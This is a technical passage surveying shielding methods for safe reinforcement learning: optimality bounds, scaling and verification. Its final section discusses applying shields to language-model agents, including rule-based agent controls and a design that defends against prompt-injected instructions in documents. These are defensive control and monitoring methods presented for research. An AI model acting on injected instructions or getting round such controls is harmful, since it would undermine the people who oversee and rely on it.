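The most direct way to find the best safe policy is to try every safe policy and keep the one with the lowest cost, but Junges and colleagues point out that this takes far too many trials. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. Their method therefore tries a whole list of allowed actions at a time. It tracks the cost of the best safe policy so far (the upper bound) and a cost that no policy can go below (the lower bound).

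The program needs the transition probabilities and a minimum cost for each action. At first, it assumes that every action costs only this minimum. Each round then has four steps:

1. The SMT solver from the section on small risks finds a safe list that contains none of the policies excluded so far.
2. The agent runs Q-learning on this list and settles on its cheapest policy. The program replaces the assumed costs of the actions the agent has tried with their true costs.
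3. Using the updated costs, the program calculates the lowest cost that any policy could have, safe or not. This is the new lower bound.
4. If the best cost so far equals the lower bound or meets a target set by the designer, the program stops. Otherwise, it excludes the learned policy and starts the next round.

To exclude a policy σ, the program gives the solver one more condition:

¬y(s₁, σ(s₁)) ∨ ¬y(s₂, σ(s₂)) ∨ …

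The new list must leave out σ's action in at least one state. The solver can add such a condition without starting over, which is one reason Junges and colleagues chose that solver.

Their example with four actions shows how a second round can correct a bad first list. The agent chooses a or b in s₀ and c or d in s₁, and only the combination of a and c is unsafe. Suppose a has cost 2, b has cost 10, and c and d have cost 0. At first, the program has only a lower bound of 1 on the cost of a and of b.

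The first list happens to leave out a. The agent learns that b costs 10 and settles on b and c. The lower bound is 1, because a might cost that little. The program then excludes "b with c". A list containing c would now have to leave out both a and b, which would leave the agent no action in s₀, so the solver drops c and allows a, b and d. In the second round, the agent learns that a costs 2. No policy can cost less, so the bounds meet and the program stops.

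Junges and colleagues prove that the method is complete. Each round excludes at least one safe policy, and a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic ones, so the search eventually covers them all. In the worst case, it goes through them one at a time, like the direct approach.

Even a full search covers only policies that take a fixed action in each state. In the previous section's example, where tossing a coin raised the return from 10 to 13, a full search would find a return of only 10. If the bounds meet, the result is stronger than that of a full search, because the lower bound also applies to policies that use chance or memory.

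The table shows the last round reported for each task:

| Task | Round | Best cost after round 1 | Best cost so far | Lower bound | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a janitor | 2 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Machine following a line, smaller version | 13 | 717.1 | 716.5 | 715.9 | 716.0 |
| Machine following a line, larger version | 8 | 968.2 | 966.7 | 965.6 | 966.0 |
| Explorer with unreliable radio, smaller version | 3 | 113.3 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 54.5 |
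| Explorer with unreliable radio, larger version | 7 | 163.1 | 78.2 | 0.42 | 72.9 |

The bounds didn't meet in any of these tasks. The janitor robot had found the best safe policy after one round, but the program could certify only that the policy's cost was at most 5.5% above the optimum. The second list took more than twice as long to compute as the first and changed neither bound. For the smaller line-following task, the certified gap after 13 rounds was below 0.1%.

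The search helped the explorer most. In the smaller task, three rounds roughly halved its cost and brought it within about 5% of the optimum. But the lower bound of 0.3 didn't rule out a policy with a cost almost 200 times lower. This bound is the cost for an explorer that never uses its radio, although the safety rule forbids it to travel far without contacting its controller. Further rounds can't raise the bound, because 0.3 is the true cost of crossing without the radio.

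The same problem arises in every task where the best safe policy is worse than the best policy overall. Once the program knows all the costs, the lower bound is the cost of the best policy without the safety rule, so the bounds can meet only if some safe policy is just as good. In the drone example from the first section, flying through the gap between the buildings yields 9.99 and taking the detour yields 9. Although the detour is the best safe policy, the bounds would stay 0.99 apart however long the search ran.

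As a remedy, Junges and colleagues suggest using multi-objective model checking to calculate the lowest cost among policies that also satisfy the safety rule, which would exclude the silent explorer. They leave this to future work.

### A bound from the calculation error

The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs no search, because it leaves every safe policy available if the verifier has the exact minimum risk achievable from each state. In practice, the verifier uses values that are slightly too high, so the shield reserves slightly too much budget for each next state and may block a policy that needs its whole budget.

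In their later work on robust shields, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the resulting loss. Suppose the undiscounted return of every run lies between −B and B. The shield loss is then at most 2Bε, where

ε = d / (d + p − β)

- p is the risk threshold (λ in earlier sections).
- β is the shield's value for the lowest achievable risk from the starting state. It must be below p.
- d is the largest error in any state, meaning the shield's value minus the true lowest risk.

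If the model has intervals instead of exact probabilities, "risk" means the risk under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

With d = 0.001, p = 0.1, β = 0.05 and B = 1, ε is 0.001/0.051, or about 0.0196. The loss is therefore at most about 0.04, on a scale where returns range from −1 to 1.

The proof shows where the formula comes from. The best safe policy has a risk of at most p, but because of the error, following it under the shield may take a budget of up to p + d. The agent can make up the difference by tossing a weighted coin at the start. With probability ε, it switches to a very cautious policy that needs a budget of only β. Its average budget is then

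(1 − ε)(p + d) + εβ

and the formula for ε makes this equal to p. In the example, 0.9804 × 0.101 + 0.0196 × 0.05 = 0.1. The agent behaves like the best safe policy in about 98% of runs. In the other 2%, it loses at most the difference between a return of 1 and a return of −1. If returns can't be negative, this difference is at most 1, and the same argument halves the bound.

The bound becomes useless when the threshold is close to the lowest achievable risk. The table keeps β = 0.05, d = 0.001 and B = 1:

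| Threshold p | ε | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 0.051 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.0501 | 0.909 | 1.82 |

As p approaches β, the bound approaches 2, the largest possible difference between two returns. The cautious policy then saves hardly any budget, so the agent has to choose it almost every time. The designer can lower the bound by running the verification for longer, which reduces the error. With p = 0.0501 and an error of 0.000001, the bound falls to about 0.02. If the shield's values are exact, d is zero and so is the loss.

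For discounted returns with rewards between −Z and Z, the bound is 2Zε/(1 − γ). Both versions also require the shield's model to include all the information that the best safe policy uses. Suppose one parcel in ten is urgent, and a drone flies through a gap with a crash risk of 0.1 only when its parcel is urgent. Its overall risk is 0.01. If the model leaves out the parcels, a shield with a threshold of 0.01 would block the flight, because it can't account for how rarely the drone takes this risk.

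### When the probabilities come from samples

In another theorem, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare a shield built from samples with the best safe policy in the real environment. They assume that the learned intervals contain the true probabilities. The bound for discounted returns is again 2Zε/(1 − γ), but ε now combines three sources of loss:

- **Calculation error.** As before, the shield's values for the learned model may be slightly too high.
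- **Model error.** The intervals also contain probabilities that differ from the true ones. Let η be the largest such difference for any action, measured by total variation distance.
- **Switching to a fallback.** The proof uses an agent that follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to a policy that is safe under all probabilities in the intervals. This adds γᵀ to ε.

Written out, ε is the smallest value over all T of

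calculation error + γᵀ + (Tη + r)/(κ + Tη + r)

Here "calculation error" is the earlier formula for ε applied to the learned model, r is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the learned model and in reality, and κ is how far the fallback's worst-case risk is below the threshold. Switching later loses less reward but lets model error build up for longer.

The bound approaches zero as data grows, but slowly. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, κ = 0.05, the calculation error and r are zero, and an action has two equally likely outcomes. After 20,000 samples, the most that the experiments used for any action, η is still about 0.007. Even with the best choice of T, ε is then about 0.85, so the theorem rules out little more than the worst 15% of conceivable losses. Reducing ε below 0.1 would take about 100 million samples of this one action.

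The undiscounted version can be even weaker. It replaces T with an upper limit on the average number of steps a run takes to reach either a bad state or a region where it stays safe permanently. The general formula for this limit gives 100 billion steps for a model with ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1.

The theorem guarantees that the loss eventually disappears, but the rewards in the experiments described earlier suggest that the theorem's bound greatly overstates the loss at realistic sample sizes.

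### Widening the shield during learning

Instead of bounding the loss from a fixed shield, a program can start with a restrictive shield and relax it as the agent learns. Anderson and colleagues start with the hand-made shield described in the previous section, which consists of a fallback policy and a set of states in which it is provably safe. They then repeat three steps:

1. **Lift.** They train a neural network to imitate the fallback and combine the two, so that the fallback acts only when the shield rejects the network's action.
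2. **Update.** They improve the network with reinforcement learning. The fallback and the safe set don't change, so the combined policy stays safe.
3. **Project.** They look for a new simple policy that imitates the combined one as closely as possible and that the verifier can prove safe. This policy and its safe set form the next shield.

The method verifies simple policies rather than the neural network itself. Anderson and colleagues tried to verify networks from their tasks with existing tools, but none of the tools could verify any network within half an hour. The simple policies divide the state space into regions and apply a linear rule in each. To imitate the network better, the program splits a region in two and fits a provably safe rule to each part. The new safe set need not contain the old one, so the shield can also become narrower in places.

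Their theorem concerns the average cost of the fallback policies over T rounds. It exceeds the cost of the best policy of this simple kind by an amount that grows at most in proportion to

σ√(1/T + e) + b + Lζ

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, e the error of the projection step and b the bias from sampling. L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ is the probability that the fallback has to step in. More rounds reduce only the 1/T. If the projection is inexact or the fallback still intervenes, part of the bound remains however long the training lasts.

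The theorem also doesn't bound how far the best simple policy falls short of the best safe policy. Its proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. This assumption rarely holds in reinforcement learning. The result shows what makes the method work better or worse, but it gives no usable figure for the optimality gap.

Heck and colleagues can also build their shield during use by adding blocked proposals after each run, as described in the section on small risks. The risk stays within the threshold in every run, and the shield gets closer to a saturated one, though it may become saturated only in the limit.

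In the experiments, widening the shield during use worked almost as well as building it from an existing record. With a threshold of 0.2 and agents trained only for reward, the widened shield allowed 94% of choices in the small corridor, compared with 97% for the shield built from a record. In the large drone environment, the figures were 73% and 74%. The difference was greater in the smaller drone environment, where the widened shield allowed 54% and the other allowed 66%.

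A saturated shield can still rule out the best safe policy, because less useful proposals may use up the allowed risk first. Convergence to a saturated shield therefore doesn't limit how much reward is lost. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early proposals with a second shield, but a filter that ignores rewards could still let less useful proposals through first.

Brorholt and colleagues, who estimate the transition probabilities during training, also do not prove a bound on the loss. Their adaptive shield may stay too strict permanently because it can keep the agent from collecting data, as described earlier. In the task near a gravity well, the agent earned 8.27 with the adaptive shield and 19.86 with a shield built from the true probabilities. The risk was below the 5% threshold with both shields, so the adaptive shield's stricter limits probably explain much of the difference.

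The frequency of shield updates also affected the results. In the same task, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the reward to −2.32. Updating it every 2,000 episodes raised the reward to 12.92 but increased the risk to 8.2%. But in a task with sinkholes, the agent earned a higher reward with updates every 250 or 500 episodes than with less frequent ones.

An optimistic shield uses the lowest risk that fits the data for each action, so it is less likely to keep a harmless action blocked because data are missing. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The agent can then collect the missing data, but it loses the protection against underestimated risks.

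### A bound against the best safe policy

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves that a widening method can approach the best safe policy. In the paper's setting, each transition has an unknown safety cost, which must stay below a limit at every step. The agent starts with a known set of states and actions within which it can complete a whole episode safely.

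The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that the safety costs and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, with unknown weights. Measuring the safety cost of one transition then provides information about others, including those from actions the algorithm hasn't tried. The algorithm estimates the weights for the safety costs, adds a margin for uncertainty and works backwards from the last step. It allows an action only if it estimates that every possible next state is safe.

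The algorithm also adds bonuses to the estimated values of transitions with little data and of poorly explored parts of the state graph before and after the current step. The bonus for later steps is necessary because something unknown several steps ahead may be the only reason an action stays blocked.

The measure of loss is the regret, the total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best safe deterministic policy. For episodes of H steps, and apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

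dH³√(dK) / Δ

where Δ is a safety-related parameter of the problem. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve the bound. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of max(dH√K, H/Δ²) on the regret, again apart from constants and logarithms. Some dependence on Δ is therefore unavoidable.

The upper bound takes many episodes to become informative. With d = 10, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it starts at an average loss of about 316,000 per episode. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the agent can't lose more than 10 in a 10-step episode. The bound drops below 10 only after about a billion episodes.

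The algorithm must also know in advance which states can follow each action. Shi and colleagues explain that no safe algorithm can guarantee a shrinking average loss without this knowledge. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that an action can lead to an unsafe state, it never tries that action, which may be the best one. If it overlooks an unsafe state that an action can lead to, the agent may end up there.

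### What each method has to know

The methods differ in how much they require in advance and in what they prove about the loss:

| Method | Needed in advance | Proven limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search through safe lists, Junges and colleagues | Transition probabilities and a minimum cost for each action | The distance between the two bounds |
| Risk budget with a known model, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Transition probabilities relevant to safety and a limit on returns or rewards | 2Bε, which more computation can reduce |
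| Risk budget with a learned model, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples of every action in every state, the possible transitions or their smallest probability, and a limit on returns or rewards | A bound that shrinks as the samples increase |
| Alternating updates, Anderson and colleagues | A worst-case model and a provably safe starting policy | A bound relative to the best simple policy |
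| Shield widened after each run, Heck and colleagues | Transition probabilities | None |
| Shield from estimated probabilities, Brorholt and colleagues | Possible transitions | None |
| Widening with known features, Shi and colleagues | Possible next states, features, the reward function and a safe starting set | An average loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K |

A limit on rewards is often the easiest item to supply, because the designer usually writes the reward function. Without it, no limit on the loss can exist, as the example with R shows. This applies to the two methods that have no proven limit on the loss, since they assume nothing about the size of the rewards.

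Accurate transition probabilities matter most because they let a designer make the shield loss of a risk budget as small as desired through computation alone, if the threshold is above the lowest achievable risk. With only samples, the designer needs more data for every improvement, and collecting it without a simulator may be dangerous.

The bounds also cover different parts of the optimality gap. The theorems of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues concern the best policy the shield allows, so PPO may still learn a much worse one. Junges and colleagues compare their lower bound with the cost of the policy the agent learned. Their certified gap of 4.6 for the janitor robot therefore includes the learning loss as well as the shield loss.

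## How large a problem can the method handle?

Most of the methods in the previous section need a shield to start from, and computing one usually means examining every state of the safety model. The backward algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of features it describes. Verification researchers call this state explosion.

### Counting the states

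The two robots of Wen and colleagues, which take turns on a grid, show how quickly the numbers grow. On an N-by-N grid, each robot can be in N² cells, and the model also records whose turn it is. This gives N² × N² × 2 = 2N⁴ states. With a third robot there would be 3N⁶. The times in the table are for two robots:

| N | States, two robots | States, three robots | Computing the shield (seconds) | Learning (seconds) |
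|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162 | 2,187 | 0.10 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 512 | 12,288 | 0.21 | 16.35 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 46,875 | 2.20 | 43.12 |
| 6 | 2,592 | 139,968 | 19.40 | 88.69 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 786,432 | 30.29 | 305.77 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 3,000,000 | 300.00 | 771.73 |

Between N = 3 and N = 10, the number of states grew about 120-fold and the time to compute the shield grew 3,000-fold. Learning still took longer than verification at every size. Adding a third robot to the largest grid would multiply the number of states by 150. Even if computation time grew only in proportion, the shield would take 12.5 hours to compute instead of five minutes.

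These times come from a 2015 laptop and are now mainly of historical interest. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. On a 10-by-10 grid, four robots give 400 million states and five give 50 billion, so a much better program may handle only one or two more robots.

### Leaving out what doesn't affect safety

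The most common remedy is a safety abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only the features that matter for safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the position of the target. If the target could be in any of 100 cells, leaving out its position divides the number of states by 100. The saving can be much larger. The Pac-Man shield described earlier left out the dots in the maze. Each dot is either eaten or not, so including 30 dots would multiply the number of states by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

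That shield also treated the ghosts one at a time. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), computing the risks for a single ghost took about six hours, and the program combined the results for four ghosts during the game. In a maze with 100 positions, Pac-Man and one ghost can be in 10,000 combinations of positions, compared with 10 billion for Pac-Man and four ghosts. However, treating the ghosts separately leaves out the danger they pose together, such as when two ghosts trap Pac-Man in a corridor from which it could escape either of them alone.

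An abstraction also depends on the designer's judgement about what is irrelevant. If the designer leaves out the drone's battery level and an empty battery causes a crash, the proof does not apply to the real drone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* states that finding a suitable abstraction takes considerable modelling expertise.

### Computing the shield during use

Most states in a large model never come up in practice. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the shield online, only for decisions the agent is about to face. They use the fact that many agents don't have to decide at every step. A service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, and the program can use that time to check the options there:

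1. It takes the current positions of the robot and of everything else that moves.
2. It builds a small MDP of the states that can arise before the robot reaches the end of the corridor and during the h steps after that.
3. A model checker computes the lowest possible risk of a collision for each corridor the robot could take next.
4. The shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one.

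If another robot chooses a route in the meantime, the program can update the risks, often by reusing earlier results.

The test used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Every computation took less than a second when the horizon, the number of steps the method looks ahead, was at most 17. Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon and averaged more than 10 seconds at close to 30 steps. The length of the snakes hardly affected it, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent never lost through a collision during training, and it later won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for an unshielded agent.

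The online shield guarantees nothing beyond its horizon. If a trap takes 20 steps to close, a shield that checks only 15 steps ahead may let the agent enter it. The method also suits only tasks with enough time between decisions, such as moving a robot down a long corridor, and may not work for a car in heavy traffic.

Sometimes the safety rule changes during use. A robot exploring an unknown building must avoid every obstacle, but it discovers them one by one. If its surroundings consist of 400 cells and each may or may not contain an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible rules, far too many to prepare a shield for each. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare only 400 shields, one for each cell, and combine the relevant ones during use.

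To combine shields, the program first keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave a state with no actions, for example when one shield allows only "left" and another only "right". The program marks such states as dangerous and runs the backward algorithm again. This run is faster than one from scratch because the prepared shields have already removed many transitions.

Preparing the shields took 19 minutes on the finest of three grids. During use, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. These updates may still be too slow for the simulated robot in these tests, which chose a new action every 0.1 seconds.

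The robot can see only a small square around itself, so the shield treats everything outside that square as an obstacle. If the robot moves and the new shield has no safe action, the robot keeps using the old one. Corsi and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe, provided that no obstacle moves. This caution limits what the robot can do, and in some simulations it got stuck. The shields are also maximally permissive only in the model, because the model divides the robot's continuous surroundings into cells.

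### Checking the network first

Even a finished shield can be slow to use. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the slowdown for an agent that had to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world. Calling the shield at every step made a run take 31 to 40 times as long, although the shield changed at most 11% of the actions.

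Their remedy is to verify the trained neural network as far as possible and call the shield only for the remaining inputs. A fast program divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. A slower program, Marabou, then tries to prove that the network never chooses an unsafe action in the regions estimated to be safe. If it finds a counterexample, the method marks the region as unsafe. There were about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so the method merges neighbouring ones to speed up lookup. Merging can add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions, which slows the method but doesn't make it less safe.

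In the simple world, the shield then had to act on only 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. The proofs took about two hours per network on a computing cluster. The five best networks had each completed 100 random trials without a collision, yet Marabou found inputs for which every one of them would choose an unsafe action.

This approach gives up protection during training, because a proof about a network holds only for its current weights and training changes them. It also requires a network that Marabou can analyse, whereas an ordinary shield doesn't depend on how the agent works. Corsi and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to do such verification for large language models.

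In the second task, in which a robot navigated without a map, the Marabou step was skipped to save time. The sampling program found no counterexample in the regions it labelled safe, but this did not prove that none existed, so the guarantee for those regions was only probabilistic.

### Where proof gives way to testing

Robots with many joints are harder still, because a grid over their continuous states quickly becomes too large. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid the grid in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They start with a simple backup controller and a small set of states in which it provably keeps the system safe. The agent may leave this set as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

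The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, to predict whether the backup controller can safely bring the system into the verified set. The program simulates the agent's proposed action followed by N steps of the backup controller. For each step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability 1 − ε. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the verified set, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

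The ellipsoids take the same time to compute however small the risk ε is, so the method can handle very small risks. An alternative is to simulate many random outcomes and count the failures, but for ε = 0.00001 and 99% confidence, the standard formula requires about 460,000 simulations per check. (The paper prints 46,000, which doesn't match its own formula.)

If each step has a risk of at most ε, a run of T steps has a risk of at most Tε. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state, ε was 0.0001 and a run lasted 1,000 steps, so the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 that a run is safe. The theorem assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the true distribution of states is close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli support the second assumption with experiments. The first assumption failed early in training, and the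 agent violated its constraints until the model had enough data.

By the end of training, the shielded agents recorded no violations in any of ten tasks. On Hopper, however, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright using only the backup controller. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded agent earned 30.7, while constrained policy optimisation earned 152 with a safety probability of 0.98. Evidently the verified set was too small, or the backup controller too weak, for the agent to use much of what it had learned. Goodall and Belardinelli describe finding large enough verified sets for complex robots as an open problem.

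*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a verified set, so it can handle a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A neural network learns to estimate the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network, the filter, learns to change the agent's action as little as possible while keeping the estimated harm below a limit. If no action meets the limit, the filter aims for the least harm. After a strong push, for example, the simulated robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from a person standing nearby.

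In a walking task, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter. This is a good result for a system of this size, but it is empirical. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect filter would preserve the best safe policy, as in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, but they state that this is no guarantee for the filter they trained. They describe the learned estimate as practical "instead of a formal certificate". Training also relies on stored examples of unsafe behaviour, so the agent has to experience violations, at least in simulation.

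A formal guarantee becomes an empirical one when a learned estimate with no proven error bound replaces a proof. For the robot without a map, this happened when the researchers left out Marabou. With Gaussian processes, the calculation is still a proof, but its premises rest partly on experiments. FAITH learns which actions are safe, so all the evidence that the finished robot is safe comes from tests.

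### Tools and uses outside simulation

For small problems, much of the difficulty used to come from the software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have rarely used shielding in reinforcement learning, partly because users had to translate the verification program's output by hand. Its Python library, TempestPy, connects the shield generator Tempest to Gymnasium, the interface that many learning programs use, so users can build and apply a shield from an ordinary training script.

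A companion library, MiniGridSafe, also automates the modelling for grid worlds. The user can add slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat the last action, and opponents that patrol or follow the agent. The library generates the matching formal model, in which any opponent is assumed to be hostile. For other environments, the user must write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. TempestPy stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces. The developers plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states with one formula.

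Könighofer and colleagues write that shields for reinforcement learning were first applied to computer games and only recently to robotics and autonomous driving, where they call the work first steps. Some methods have been tested on real robots. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2019) describes a real quadrotor that learned in flight with a safety filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The drone controllers from *Safety Filtering While Training* also flew outside the simulator. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their policies qualitatively on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, without measuring a failure rate. Each of these is a research demonstration on a single type of robot, and the humanoid's filter has no formal guarantee.

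### Agents that act through language and software

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose applying the same principle to far more general AI systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. They argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems in critical roles, because tests cover only some of the situations that may arise. The five networks that passed 100 trials and still had unsafe inputs are a small example.

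A shield has the same three parts: an MDP, a safety property and an algorithm such as the backward one. The shield's safety proof doesn't depend on the agent, so if the agent were a language model with billions of parameters, nobody would have to verify the model.

The main objection is that no adequate world model or specification exists for an agent with such broad abilities. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models rather than to the physical world, and that the threats of greatest concern are too complex to model with the necessary precision. The effect of an email, for instance, depends on what its reader knows and wants. A program can check, at least roughly, the rule "never send a customer's file outside the company", but nobody has a formal definition of "never mislead a customer" that would cover every possible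 message.

The number of actions is also an obstacle. A language model that chooses each token (a word or word fragment) from 50,000 options can produce about 10⁴⁷ different messages of just ten tokens. A shield could not list the safe ones in advance. It would have to check each proposed message, as replacement does, and would still need a criterion for deciding which messages are safe.

Work on software agents has therefore concentrated on actions with a clear form, such as calls to other programs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that name an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person before it deletes files. In the paper's tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write and execute code. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way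 to protect agents against instructions hidden in the documents they read. One language model turns the user's request into a program without seeing those documents. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each call.

These systems resemble a shield that enforces a rule without computing a winning region. This may be enough for many software tasks, because an agent that is about to send a confidential file can simply not send it. A speeding train can't avoid an accident by doing nothing, so its shield has to look ahead. Some rules also depend on past actions, such as "after reading a confidential file, never write to an outside address", but an automaton with a few states can keep track of these.

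Looking ahead is necessary again when stopping would itself cause harm, for example halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system. The designer then needs a model of what each further step can lead to, which seems feasible for a single database. The case for extending the method is therefore fairly strong for agents with a limited set of well-understood tools. It is much weaker for agents that can write to anyone about anything, because the harm may depend on how people respond, and no available model predicts that reliably.
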